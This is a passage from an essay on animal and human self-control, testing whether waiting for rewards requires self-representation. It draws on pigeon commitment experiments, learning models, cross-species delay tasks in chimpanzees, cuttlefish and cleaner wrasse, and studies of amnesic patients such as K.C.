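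It is unclear whether this is self-control, because the bird never has to hold back. When it makes its early choice, no immediate reward is on offer, and by the time the small reward would have been available, the apparatus has removed it. *Commitment using punishment* (1996) comes closer to a test of restraint. It gave pigeons an early choice between two paths, on one of which taking the smaller reward brought punishment. The birds chose that path more often as the delays grew, but they could still take the smaller reward there, and occasionally they did and were punished. A bird on that path that waited for the larger reward was passing up a smaller one it could have taken, although it may have done so mainly from fear of the punishment.

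Choosing early can also help a bird that is made to do so. In *Early commitment facilitates optimal choice by pigeons* (Zentall, Case and Berry, 2016), one key gave food and ended the trial, while the other gave the same food and then let the bird peck the first key for a second helping. Four pigeons had to choose 20 seconds before the first food arrived, and by the end of training they made the better choice 86 per cent of the time. Four others got food immediately after choosing and made the better choice 40 per cent of the time. The title calls this commitment, but the birds could still switch keys during the 20 seconds. They seldom did, and most of their switches corrected a bad first choice.

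### How a bird can commit without foreseeing its weakness

Ainslie describes the birds that pecked the early key as "motivated to forestall their own future behavior". The pecks they prevented would have been their own, but the birds need not have represented them that way. John Perry followed a trail of sugar round the supermarket, looking for the shopper who was spilling it, without knowing that he was that shopper. Perry at least represented a shopper, whereas the pigeon may not represent a future pecker of any kind. Learning from past trials could be enough to make it peck the early key, as Rachlin and Green's design illustrates.

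1. At the later choice, the bird always takes the smaller reward.
2. So whenever it has chosen the path that keeps both rewards open, 2 units of food have followed after T seconds. Whenever it has chosen the restricted path, 4 units have followed after T + 4 seconds.
3. Each time food arrives, the value of the path the bird chose moves towards the value of that food at that delay. If k is 1, the open path settles at 2/(1 + T) and the restricted path at 4/(5 + T).
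4. The bird chooses the path with the higher value. If T is 1 second, that is the open path (1 against 0.67). If T is 10 seconds, it is the restricted path (0.18 against 0.27).

The bird's later choice affects the value of the open path. A bird that always waited at the second choice would have earned 4 units on either path and would value the two paths equally. But the value doesn't depend on why the small reward came. If a machine had delivered it after T seconds, with no second choice, the open path would have had the same value. So the bird can treat its own weakness as a fact about what that path leads to.

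The third step assumes that the bird discounts over the whole delay from the first peck to the food. In temporal difference learning, a standard model of how animals learn from reward, the learner estimates the value of each situation from the value of the next. If such a learner restarted a hyperbolic discount at every step, it would value the later choice at 2 and the restricted path at 0.8, and then divide both by 1 + T. The open path would have the higher value at every T, so the learner would never commit.

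Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, examined four temporal difference models meant to produce hyperbolic discounting and report that this problem kept three of them from committing. The fourth, their own, could commit. It runs many exponential learners in parallel, each with its own discount rate and its own estimate of every situation's value.

Suppose each learner multiplies a reward's value by some factor γ for every second of delay, and these factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of γ^D across the learners is then 1/(1 + D), which is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. With the pigeons' two rewards, learners with γ below about 0.84 always favour the smaller and those with γ above that always favour the larger, however far off the rewards are. But when both rewards are 10 seconds further off, the learners with low γ give almost no value to either,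 so those with high γ largely determine the average. The system as a whole then switches its preference to the larger reward and commits itself, although no part of it represents the system or predicts what it will do.

The model shows that a system can commit itself without self-representation, though pigeons may do it some other way. The model predicts that commitment depends heavily on the exact shape of the discount curve, so two individuals with nearly the same k can differ over whether to commit. This could explain why only a minority of Ainslie's birds committed, although some of the others may never have pecked the early key often enough to learn what it did. The model also predicts that the most impulsive agents should have the strongest preference for committing. In people, *Restricting Temptations* found that those who did worst by willpower alone gained most from the chance to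 commit.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also describe how foresight could be involved. A deliberative system in the brain might search through future possibilities, find that a more impulsive system will take the smaller reward, and avoid the choice. They say nobody knows how much commitment depends on this kind of insight, though some psychologists, including Baumeister, have assumed that the insight is necessary.

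The two explanations make different predictions about a bird that learns patience. Suppose a pigeon regularly commits itself in advance, and a trainer then presents only the later choice and teaches it to wait for the larger reward. If the bird foresees its own choices, it should stop committing itself immediately, because it no longer has any impatience to guard against. If it relies on learned values, it should keep committing itself until it has again taken the option that leaves the choice open and found that this now leads to more food.

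Until someone shows that pigeons need foresight to commit themselves, the learned-value explanation is preferable because it is simpler. If defenders of the some-forms thesis say that commitment in advance is the form of self-control that requires a concept of "I", they have to explain what the concept would add to the four steps above. They could make a better case by saying that committing oneself against a temptation one has never given in to requires a thought about oneself. The woman may lock up her savings before she has ever raided them, whereas the pigeon's values reflect only what has already followed its choices. Nothing in the pigeon experiments counts against this version of the thesis, although a program that predicts its own later choices might.

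### Impatience or confusion?

All this assumes that the pigeon at the second key is impatient. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* notes that animals in these tests typically discount half of a reward's value within 1 to 5 seconds, which corresponds to a k between 0.2 and 1 per second. Such steep discounting is suspicious in animals that have to forage. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, argue that the tests measure time preference badly. Their four rhesus monkeys waited longer when deciding when to leave a patch of food than when facing the standard choice, and the k from the standard choice fitted their foraging poorly. Hayden developed the criticism in a review the following year.

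One proposed explanation is that the animals misjudge the time after the reward. Every trial in Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment lasted 60 seconds, so a bird that took the smaller reward waited longer for the next trial and got half as much food per minute. A bird might want as much food per second as possible but count only τ seconds of the time after the delay. It would then rank the rewards by A/(D + τ), which gives the same ranking as A/(1 + kD) with k = 1/τ. If it counted one second, it would behave like the animal in the example, including the reversal at 3 seconds, and would commit itself for the same reason. So neither the reversal nor the commitment shows whether the bird is impatient or fails to count most of the minute.

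Some direct evidence points to confusion. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* cites experiments in which animals discounted less when a cue marked the length of the delay after the reward, or when that delay ended with a small reward. An animal that simply disliked waiting for food would have little reason to choose differently because of a cue about what happens afterwards.

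*Rationalizing Decision-Making* replies that animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes too accurately for misjudged delays to be the full explanation, and that earlier studies found no such clear effect of the time between trials. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a pigeon could time a gap accurately without connecting it to the peck that came before.

A better reply is that the patience seen in foraging tasks may not be patience either. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, gave six pigeons a standard choice and two foraging versions. All three offered two helpings of grain after 5 to 55 seconds or four helpings after 60. In the standard choice, the birds preferred the smaller reward. In the foraging versions, they preferred whichever reward they got by staying at the patch,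 and they tended to stay even when both rewards took equally long or staying took more effort.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues also warn that the larger reward was not always the better choice. With a fixed 40 seconds between trials, and leaving out the time spent eating, two helpings after 5 seconds give a bird about 2.7 helpings a minute, while four helpings after 60 seconds give it 2.4. It would be wrong to call a bird impulsive for taking the quicker food in that case.

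Confusion probably explains part of the steep discounting in these tests, though nobody has yet shown how much. This doesn't support the view that commitment requires self-representation, since a confused bird can commit by the same four steps. But it could weaken the pigeons as a counterexample to the all-forms thesis. If the small reward looks better up close only because the bird overlooks the wait that follows, the early peck avoids a mistake about time, and there may be no impulse for it to control. Repeating Rachlin and Green's experiment with a cue for that wait would help settle the matter. If the birds still took the small reward up close and still chose the restricted path from a distance, it would be much harder to dismiss them as confused.

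## Chimpanzees, cuttlefish and cleaner fish: does waiting go with self-recognition?

Comparing species is a crude way to test whether self-representation helps animals wait, but no experimenter can remove a chimpanzee's sense of itself and see whether it still waits. If self-representation helps, species that recognise themselves in a mirror should tend to wait longer than species that don't. Even a perfect match between the two abilities would not prove much, but a clear mismatch would remove one reason for connecting them.

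### Chimpanzees, candies and toys

Chimpanzees fit the prediction best, since they pass the mark test and wait well. Theodore Evans and Michael Beran of Georgia State University gave them an accumulation task with candies. BioEd Online's *Chimps practise self control* reports that the older animals waited up to about 18 minutes.

To find out how the chimpanzees managed to wait, Evans and Beran gave them toys in some trials. According to Scientific American's *Monkey See, Monkey Ignore*, the chimpanzees let about 17 candies pile up when they had toys and about 11 when they had none. This shows only that distraction helps, since a chimpanzee holding a toy is less likely to grab a candy, whatever its reason for picking up the toy.

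In the control condition, the chimpanzees had the toys but could not reach the candies, so they had no choice but to wait. They played less than when the candies were within reach. If they had been playing out of boredom, they should have played at least as much when there was nothing else to do. Beran told the online magazine Inverse that the chimpanzees used the toys strategically, not incidentally.

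Does this mean that a chimpanzee monitors its own impulse? The control makes boredom an unlikely explanation, but it leaves several others:

- The chimpanzee notices its urge to grab the candies and picks up a toy to weaken it.
- Candies within reach make the chimpanzee restless, so it fiddles with whatever is nearby.
- Playing beside a reachable pile has led to more candies in the past, so the chimpanzee has learned to play there.

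A chimpanzee that distracts itself represents something about itself only if it notices its urge, and even then it need not think of the urge as its own. *Chimpanzee Cognitive Control* discusses self-distraction alongside metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. But its evidence for metacognition comes from a different task, in which chimpanzees had to seek information.

A later experiment makes it less likely that chimpanzees use distraction as a general strategy. In *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?*, chimpanzees waited for candies with or without physical access to a partner. They hardly interacted with the partner, and did not wait longer when they had access to one. If they had understood that distraction helps with waiting, they might have groomed the partner, though guarding their candies may have kept them from doing so.

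A better test would be to put the toys in another room. If a chimpanzee that had never used toys during a wait fetched one before the first candy arrived, neither restlessness nor past reward would easily explain it.

### A hose instead of fruit

The chimpanzees could see the candies they were waiting for, but Mathias and Helena Osvath of Lund University studied apes that had to prepare for a reward they could not see. According to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*, they showed two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan how to get fruit soup with a hose. The apes then had to choose between the hose and a favourite fruit, 70 minutes before they could get at the soup, and they took the hose more often than the fruit. This is a delay choice, so it demands less continued restraint than waiting for the candies.

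The Osvaths concluded that the apes had mentally experienced the coming event in advance, which would be episodic future thinking. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf, Michael Corballis and Emma Collier-Baker questioned this conclusion in a published comment, and Mathias Osvath defended it in *Great ape foresight is looking great*.

The hose may have become valuable in itself because soup had followed it before. The Osvaths tried to rule this out by offering the apes unfamiliar objects, only one of which would work like the hose. The apes tended to choose that one. Past reward for that object can't explain the choice, although the apes may have been drawn to whatever most resembled a hose.

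Even if the apes were planning, they need not have pictured themselves drinking. The thought "hollow thing now, soup later" is enough to pick the right tool, and it is X without S(X). The result also doesn't clearly refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can plan for future needs. An ape that always likes fruit soup wants it at the moment of choosing, so it doesn't have to foresee a later desire.

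*Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008) complicates the Osvaths' claim further. Three chimpanzees planned ahead in a tool task, but all the chimpanzees in the study failed when they had to save objects to trade with a person later. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees plan only when the outcome depends solely on their own behaviour. If an ape could picture itself at a later meal, it is not obvious why having to trade with a human would stop it from planning, unless it did not expect the human to cooperate.

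### Monkeys and cuttlefish

*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* mentions, but does not adopt, the conservative view that only great apes have convincingly shown self-recognition. Monkeys generally fail the standard mark test, although the 2010 study mentioned earlier claims that rhesus monkeys recognise themselves despite failing it. If waiting depended on self-recognition, apes should be much more patient than monkeys.

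There is no such sharp drop. In *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) anticipation of food return*, Dufour, Pelé and colleagues (2007) gave five chimpanzees an exchange task with pieces of cookie, and later studies gave monkeys much the same task. *Cleaner fish and other wrasse match primates* (Aellen, Dufour and Bshary, 2021) compares the results. Chimpanzees, two species of macaque and brown capuchins all tended to give up early when a delay was too long for them, as the dogs Bonnie and Ellie did. These monkeys could apparently judge whether a reward was worth the wait. Marmosets and tamarins wait less and, unlike the other monkeys, don't wait longer for larger rewards. But all of these monkeys are on the same side of the mirror divide, so that divide cannot explain the differences among them.

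Cuttlefish are molluscs, and there is no good evidence that they recognise themselves. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) offered them two foods behind separate clear doors. The door to a piece of raw prawn opened at once, and the door to a live shrimp, which they preferred, opened later. If a cuttlefish went for the prawn, it lost the shrimp. The cuttlefish tolerated delays of 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp's door never opened, they took the prawn without waiting, so they weren't just slow to eat.

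Smithsonian magazine's *Cuttlefish Show Impressive Ability to Exert Self-Control* reports that six juvenile cuttlefish took part. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* mentions that two more refused.

The cuttlefish also learned to associate one of two visual cues with food, and then to switch when the experimenters swapped the cues. Those that had waited longer learned better. With only six animals, one unusual individual could have produced this correlation, but Eisenreich and Hayden (2018), in *Cognitive Science*, discuss a study with a similar result, in which chimpanzees with more self-control also scored higher on general intelligence. Good learners may wait longer because they work out sooner that the second door will open, which they can do without thinking about themselves.

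In the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast learning cuttlefish pass snacking test*, Schnell offers a different explanation for why cuttlefish wait. Cuttlefish spend most of their time camouflaged and motionless, and every hunting trip exposes them to predators. Their ability to wait for better food may be a by-product of this way of life.

### A fish that may know its own face

The most useful comparison is with the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, a reef fish about as long as a finger. It eats parasites off larger fish, known as its clients. It prefers their mucus, but a client that loses mucus may swim off or chase the wrasse. To keep feeding, the wrasse therefore forgoes the food it likes best.

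The cleaner fish also has the strongest claim to self-recognition of any fish. In *Further evidence*, all 14 fish with a brown mark on the throat scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Brown marks look like parasites, and blue and green marks had no such effect.

Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, then tested the fish with photographs. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers alike. After passing the mirror test, they became less aggressive towards pictures of themselves and of their own face on a stranger's body. They still attacked pictures of a stranger's face on their own body. Kohda and colleagues infer that the fish hold a mental image of their own face. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity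 precisely realize their body size*, extend the claim to the fish's body size.

*Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* is a sceptical commentary on the group's first mirror study. In front of the mirror, the fish swam upside down and repeated certain odd movements up to 400 times a day. They may or may not have been testing the reflection. Fish also have no hands to touch the mark with. The fish turned so that they could have seen the marked side in the mirror, but it was hard to tell whether they looked.

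Some of these doubts have since weakened. In the later experiments, fish scraped without a mirror only when the researchers deliberately injected the mark deeper, which makes it less likely that the usual mark itches. The fish might have stopped attacking photographs of their own face because they had learned, over days in front of a mirror, that it was harmless, and not because they recognised it as their own. But familiarity can't easily explain another result. Kohda and colleagues showed eight fish a photograph of themselves with a mark on the throat, and six then rubbed their own throats. They did not do this after seeing a familiar fish with the same mark.

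So the cleaner wrasse probably connects the face in the mirror with its own body. If making this connection helps an animal wait, the cleaner wrasse should be able to wait longer than related species.

### The relatives wait as well

Aellen and colleagues tested cleaner wrasse, a second cleaner species called *Labroides bicolor*, and two species of *Halichoeres*, wrasse that don't clean other fish. The other three species have no mirror evidence comparable to the cleaner wrasse's. Each fish had one item of food within reach and, in the main test, could see four items behind a clear barrier. The barrier came up if the fish left the single item alone until the end of the delay, but if it ate early, it lost the larger meal. A fish that succeeded in at least one of 16 trials went on to a longer delay.

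One cleaner wrasse waited 480 seconds, as long as the chimpanzees in the exchange task. The longest wait was 30 seconds for the other cleaner species, *L. bicolor*, and 60 seconds for *Halichoeres*. The advantage that the prediction requires depends on the one fish that waited 480 seconds, since only 4 of the 13 cleaner wrasse succeeded at 30 seconds, compared with 5 of 7 *L. bicolor* and 3 of 4 *Halichoeres*. The species did not differ significantly overall (p = .38), but with only four *Halichoeres*, the study could easily have missed a difference.

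Cleaner wrasse waited up to 480 seconds for more food, but no longer than 7 seconds for better food. A fish presumably has the same image of its face in both tests, so the image can't explain why it waits much longer for more food. Aellen and colleagues point to the fish's diet instead. A cleaner that passes up mucus gets more to eat over time, but it normally gains nothing by refusing a parasite to wait for mucus. This explains the difference better, but not why the *Halichoeres* waited too.

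The cleaners showed one sign of understanding the task better. Two cleaner wrasse and two *L. bicolor* gave up significantly early in the trial, as the macaques and dogs had, but no *Halichoeres* did. For some of these four fish, waiting may have faded over the session. Either way, *L. bicolor* shared the pattern, so it seems to go with cleaning rather than with known self-recognition.

Objects in the tank did not significantly help either cleaner species, and the fish mostly ignored them. The best-performing fish had its own routine of inspecting the single item, circling up to the surface and looking towards the experimenter.

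This comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody has shown that *L. bicolor* or the *Halichoeres* would fail a mark test, and if they passed, the contrast would disappear. Also, the fish that waited came from reefs off Moorea in French Polynesia, while those in the mirror experiments came from ornamental fish shops in Japan, so we don't know whether the individuals that recognise themselves are also the patient ones. An obvious next step would be to give the same fish both tests, ideally testing their waiting before and after they first see a mirror.

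Cleaner wrasse did not get past the early stages of either a visual or a spatial test of working memory in a 2025 study, *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages*. Their ability to wait therefore need not be part of a general sophistication that includes a sense of self.

### Brains, bodies and diet

Beran's *The comparative science of "self-control"* discusses two large comparisons that suggest what does predict performance. In one, Jeffrey Stevens (2014) compared 13 primate species by the delay at which they valued a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one equally. Species that scored higher on a combined measure of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range waited longer. Neither brain size relative to the body nor social group size predicted waiting.

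MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave their 36 species a second test besides the cylinder task. An animal repeatedly found food in one place, watched the experimenter move it, and then had to avoid searching in the old place. Absolute brain volume was again the best predictor of performance, and group size was a poor one. Breadth of diet also seemed to matter. But both tasks measure inhibition, so only Stevens's study bears directly on waiting.

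Neither study included mirror recognition as a predictor, but both show why a simple comparison of apes with monkeys would be misleading. Great apes pass the mark test, but they also have large bodies, large brains and long lives. If they wait longer, their size could explain it, because large bodies use energy more slowly for their weight and going without food for a minute affects them less. The wrasse are a better test because they are closely related to each other and similar in size.

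Body size does not fully explain how long animals wait either. A cuttlefish is small and short-lived, and Stevens's result, which covers only primates, would not have led anyone to expect it to wait two minutes.

### Why the waits do not form a ranking

| Species | Task | Longest wait | Mirror evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | accumulating candies | about 18 min | passes |
| Chimpanzee | exchange, more food | about 8 min | passes |
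| Dog | exchange, more food | 10 min 40 s | fails |
| Carrion crow | exchange, better food | 10 min | fails |
| Cuttlefish | leaving prawn for live shrimp | 130 s | no good evidence |
| Cleaner wrasse | leaving food on a plate, more food | 8 min | passes, disputed |
| Cleaner wrasse | leaving food on a plate, better food | 7 s | passes, disputed |
| *L. bicolor* | leaving food on a plate, more food | 30 s | no comparable evidence |
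| *Halichoeres* | leaving food on a plate, more food | 60 s | no comparable evidence |

This table doesn't rank the species by self-control, because some tasks make waiting harder than others. In an exchange, a dog or crow has to hold food in its mouth or beak without swallowing it, while a wrasse can swim to the other end of the tank. In an accumulation task, the animal sees its reward grow with each new candy.

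Aellen and colleagues suspect that waiting may be easier for fish than for mammals and birds, because fish are cold-blooded and use energy more slowly. They had also fed their fish mashed prawn shortly before the test.

The longest wait an animal reaches also depends heavily on the rule for moving to the next delay. Suppose an animal has a 10 per cent chance of waiting through each trial. If it needs one success in 16 trials, it reaches the next delay with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. If it needs three successes, the probability falls to about 21 per cent. The same animal could therefore look much more patient under the first rule.

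A task that suits one species' way of life can even reverse the expected ranking of species. In *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012) gave animals a choice between two options, only one of which led to a second helping. Pigeons solved much the same task when they had to choose early. Adult cleaner wrasse, whose client fish may leave if they have to wait, did better than all three primates. But neither option gave food sooner, so the animals had no temptation to resist.

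## People with amnesia who cannot imagine their own future

Studying people with brain damage allows a more direct test than comparing species. People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, to remember particular events from their lives. Some people with hippocampal damage can't recall such events or imagine future ones, although they can talk and reason normally. If people are patient because they imagine their own future, those with this damage should be unusually impatient.

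### Picturing oneself later

Seinstra, Grzymek and Kalenscher (2015), in *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*, describe the hypothesis that people need a representation of their own future states to judge how valuable a later reward will be, and so whether it is worth the wait. On this hypothesis, they also use the representation to stay motivated when a temptation comes up. The woman saving for a car would open a savings account because she can picture herself driving, and the same picture would stop her from raiding the account in a bad month. Nearly all the evidence is about the initial decision to wait (delay choice) rather than sticking to that decision (delay maintenance).

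The main support comes from an experiment that Jan Peters and Christian Büchel published in 2010. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (Houser, 2025) recounts that participants repeatedly chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Some trials included a cue to an event the participant had planned for the day the later reward was due. These cues reduced how much participants discounted the later reward.

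Hu, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *A Reduction in Delay Discounting by Using Episodic Future Imagination*, repeated this with 22 young adults. Each prepared two future events for each of six delays, from a week to a year, and described them in an interview. They then chose between 20 euros that day and a larger sum later. In half the trials they saw a cue word for one of the events, and in the other half they saw a row of hash signs. Participants again discounted less when they saw the cue words.

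The benefit of imagining future events doesn't always appear, although *A fragile effect* calls it well established and Dubois, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting*, describe it as reliable. Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues (2019), in *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, had 250 people either imagine future events, remember past ones, imagine something different happening in the present, or describe what was around them. The participants then made their choices with no cues on the screen, and the four groups did not differ significantly.

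A difference appeared only among the 88 people who had given at least one event the highest vividness rating. In this subgroup, past events and imagined present ones reduced discounting about as much as future ones. If that is right, the benefit may come from distracting people from what is available now. However, the third experiment in *A fragile effect* found a benefit only from imagining future events, not from memories or from thinking about the future in general terms.

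None of these comparisons separates S(X) from X, because participants were always imagining or remembering their own experiences. Even a large benefit would support only the aid thesis. To find out whether patience requires imagining the future, we have to study people who can't imagine it.

### K.C. and five other patients

The patient known as K.C. had a motorcycle accident at 30 and lost his memory of every event in his life. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds, K.C. said he didn't know. When Tulving asked him to describe his state of mind as he tried to think about it, he said "Blank, I guess". He compared it to someone telling him to find a chair in an empty room.

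Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, gave K.C. choices between sums of money. He could not imagine how he would spend the money, but he discounted later sums systematically and to a degree within the range of healthy controls. The finding surprised Shayna Rosenbaum, the senior author, who told YFile, York University's news site, that one might expect this kind of amnesia to destroy decisions about the future as well.

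"Within the range of controls" is a fairly weak claim about a single patient, because healthy people's discount rates vary widely. K.C. could have become much more impatient after his accident and still have counted as normal. Testing more patients gives stronger evidence. In her dissertation, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) tested six, including K.C.

Kwan first measured how well the patients could imagine the future. Each patient saw a single word on a screen and had five minutes to imagine, in as much detail as possible, an event that might happen to him in the next five years. He did this for five future events and also recalled five past ones. Kwan counted the details that belonged to each event, leaving out general facts and repetitions, and compared the results with those of 16 healthy older adults.

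| Patient | Age at testing | Cause of damage | Percentile, past events | Percentile, future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 57 | motorcycle accident | below 1st | below 1st |
| D.A. | 59 | encephalitis | 3rd–4th | 4th–5th |
| D.G. | 47 | cardiac arrest | below 1st | below 1st |
| L.D. | 61 | epilepsy and surgery | 1st–2nd | 18th–19th |
| B.L. | 52 | electrocution and cardiac arrest | 2nd | 7th–8th |
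| S.N. | 46 | stroke | 3rd–4th | 2nd |

The controls were mostly women and averaged about 72 years old, while the patients were all men and younger. Women may imagine events more specifically than men, and older people imagine them in less detail than younger people, so these differences bias the comparison in opposite directions. Race, Keane and Verfaellie (2011), in *Medial Temporal Lobe Damage Causes Deficits in Episodic Memory*, rule out another explanation, that such patients can imagine future events but have trouble putting together a narrative.

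The patients chose between a smaller sum of money now and either $100 or $2,000 after a delay of one week to ten years. A computer adjusted the immediate sum after each choice until the patient valued the two about equally. Kwan gave the same choices to 20 controls. She reports that the patients had normal discount rates, took the delay into account systematically, and were normally sensitive to risk. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues likewise report that a person with episodic amnesia was neither reckless nor impulsive.

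Of the six patients, K.C., D.G. and S.N. matter most, because they were clearly impaired at imagining the future and still discounted delayed rewards like other people. The other three are weaker test cases, because L.D. imagined the future almost normally and D.A. and B.L. were borderline.

These results are hard to reconcile with two opposing theories that Kwan discusses. Pascal Boyer proposed that the ability to imagine the future evolved because it makes people favour later rewards, in which case the patients should have been impatient. Luhmann and colleagues proposed that imagining the future reminds people how unpleasant waiting is, in which case the patients should have been unusually patient. They were neither, though both effects may exist and cancel out.

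Studies of other groups have had mixed results. Seinstra's team tested 58 healthy adults aged 60 to 89 and found no clear relationship between memory for events and discounting. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that, among people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, those who are worse at remembering events and imagining the future discount more steeply. But dementia damages much more than imagination, so it is hard to know which loss makes them impatient.

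### Why they are not "stuck in time"

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described an amnesic patient as a man without a past or future, stuck in a meaningless moment. The philosopher Carl Craver and his colleagues, including Kwan and Rosenbaum, have argued against this description. Such patients still understand that causes come before effects and that nobody can undo the past. They also treat next year as further away than next week when they make financial decisions.

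Knowing about the future is different from imagining it. A person can know that a bill is due in March without picturing themselves paying it, and K.C. could presumably know in the same way that $2,000 in three years is worth having. His inability to imagine a scene from that year would not stop him from comparing the two sums.

*An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, by Craver, Cova and colleagues, extends the argument to regret. People often choose a sure prize over a bigger one that is only likely, but prefer the bigger one when both chances fall in the same proportion. One explanation is that they anticipate how much they would regret losing a prize they could have had for certain. If so, people who can't imagine their own future shouldn't show this pattern, but the paper reports that it occurs without mental time travel. Either the pattern doesn't come from anticipated regret,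 or people can expect to regret something without imagining themselves regretting it.

### Do future cues help people who cannot imagine the future?

Two research groups published conflicting answers in 2015. Daniela Palombo and colleagues asked amnesic patients with hippocampal damage and healthy controls to imagine spending a delayed reward. Seinstra and colleagues report that this made the controls discount delayed rewards less but did not have that effect on the patients, whose discounting was normal without such prompts.

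In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues had participants select planned or likely events, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month, and imagine them before choosing. The cues reduced discounting by a normal amount in several of the patients, even though they could not imagine future events in much detail. In her dissertation, Kwan says that this was true of most of the patients.

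The cues may explain the disagreement. A patient can know as a fact that his granddaughter has a birthday next month, but he has to make up an occasion for spending the money. Kwan also found that specific, personal cues helped patients with mild or moderate amnesia imagine the future in more detail than single words did. So some of her patients may have been able to imagine more than their scores in the table suggest.

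Her method may also make the patients look more normal than they were. She compared each patient with the spread of the controls, and healthy people presumably differ in how much a cue helps them. A patient who gained nothing from the cue could still fall within the normal range if a few controls also gained nothing.

A better experiment would tell patients that their granddaughter's birthday is in a month, without asking them to imagine it, and in other trials tell them a fact about a stranger's birthday. If both facts reduced discounting, a thought about the future would be enough, without any thought about oneself. If only the fact about the granddaughter reduced it, a personal connection would seem to matter, but not an imagined scene.

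### Waiting in real time

Houser cites studies in which rats discounted more steeply after hippocampal damage, which seems to contradict the findings in people. He also mentions a proposal that the hippocampus contributes to decisions by letting one project oneself into the future. But the rats in these experiments waited out the delay and ate the food, whereas K.C. only answered questions about money.

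*The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting* (Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this difference explains the conflict. Seven amnesic patients and 16 controls chose between seeing a photograph immediately with thick black lines across it and seeing the whole photograph after 1 to 25 seconds. The screen showed how long the wait would be, and participants then had to sit through it. An extra delay every few trials kept anyone from finishing sooner by choosing the partly hidden photographs.

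As the wait for the full photograph grew longer, the controls became more willing to accept one with lines across it, while the patients mostly kept choosing to wait. According to the fitted curves, the full photograph lost half its value within 25 seconds for 13 of the 16 controls but only two of the seven patients. The same patients did not differ significantly from the controls on hypothetical choices about money.

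To describe the difference, Patt and colleagues used a more flexible version of the hyperbolic formula, which can be rewritten as

V = A / (1 + (kD)^a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola. When a is smaller, changes in the delay affect the reward's value less. If k is 0.1 per second and a is 1, the reward keeps 91 per cent of its value after 1 second and 29 per cent after 25 seconds. If a is 0.3, it keeps 67 per cent and 43 per cent. The patients' curves were flatter in this way.

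These patients are willing to wait, but this differs from ordinary patience because they seem to give the delay too little weight. The dogs Bonnie and Ellie, by contrast, gave up when a reward was not worth the delay. Patt and colleagues suggest that hippocampal damage makes it hard to combine a delay and a reward into one value, so patients ignore whichever is less noticeable. In the photograph task, the thick lines were easier to notice than the changing delays.

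The same account could explain the results in rats. In a study that Patt and colleagues discuss, the larger reward was at first always three times the smaller. Rats with hippocampal damage took longer to settle on a choice but eventually waited as long as other rats. When the ratio then changed from session to session, they behaved as if the rewards were about the same size at two to one and three to one, but chose normally again at five to one. A rat has no reason to wait in one arm of the maze unless it has learned that the arm holds more food, and learning this doesn't require picturing itself eating. Rodents with a genetic change to the hippocampus erred in the other direction and, like the patients, kept waiting as the delay grew.

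The photograph study was small, and the patients made more mistakes than the controls on trials with an obviously better option. Three patients had to repeat a session because their first answers were unusable, but the results were much the same when the original data were used.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people value rewards. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation* compared 12 patients who had damage there with 41 healthy controls. The patients discounted future money more steeply than the controls, whatever the amount.

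Such patients' impatience is more likely to come from damage to their ability to value rewards than from poor imagination. They do imagine future events in little detail, but so do people with hippocampal damage, who discount future money normally.

Cues to future events still reduced discounting in the frontal patients. This fits Kwan's results better than Palombo's, since these patients also benefited from cues despite their poor ability to imagine the future. But McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, suggest that, at least in memory, patients with hippocampal damage struggle to call up even one scene, whereas those with frontal damage may mainly struggle with how a longer event unfolds. A cue to a single moment could therefore be enough to help the frontal patients.

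### What the patients still know about themselves

Patients with hippocampal damage remember facts about their lives, such as where they live and which school they went to. K.C.'s knowledge of such facts was intact, according to *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future (2022)*. When he told Tulving "Blank, I guess", he was describing his own state of mind, which he could hardly have done without a concept of himself.

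D.G. lost some of this knowledge. When he woke up in hospital at 44, he thought he was 22 and did not remember his children. He regained these basic facts over the following months, and Kwan tested him about three years after the injury. Even when he first woke up, he still had a concept of himself, although some of what he believed about himself was wrong.

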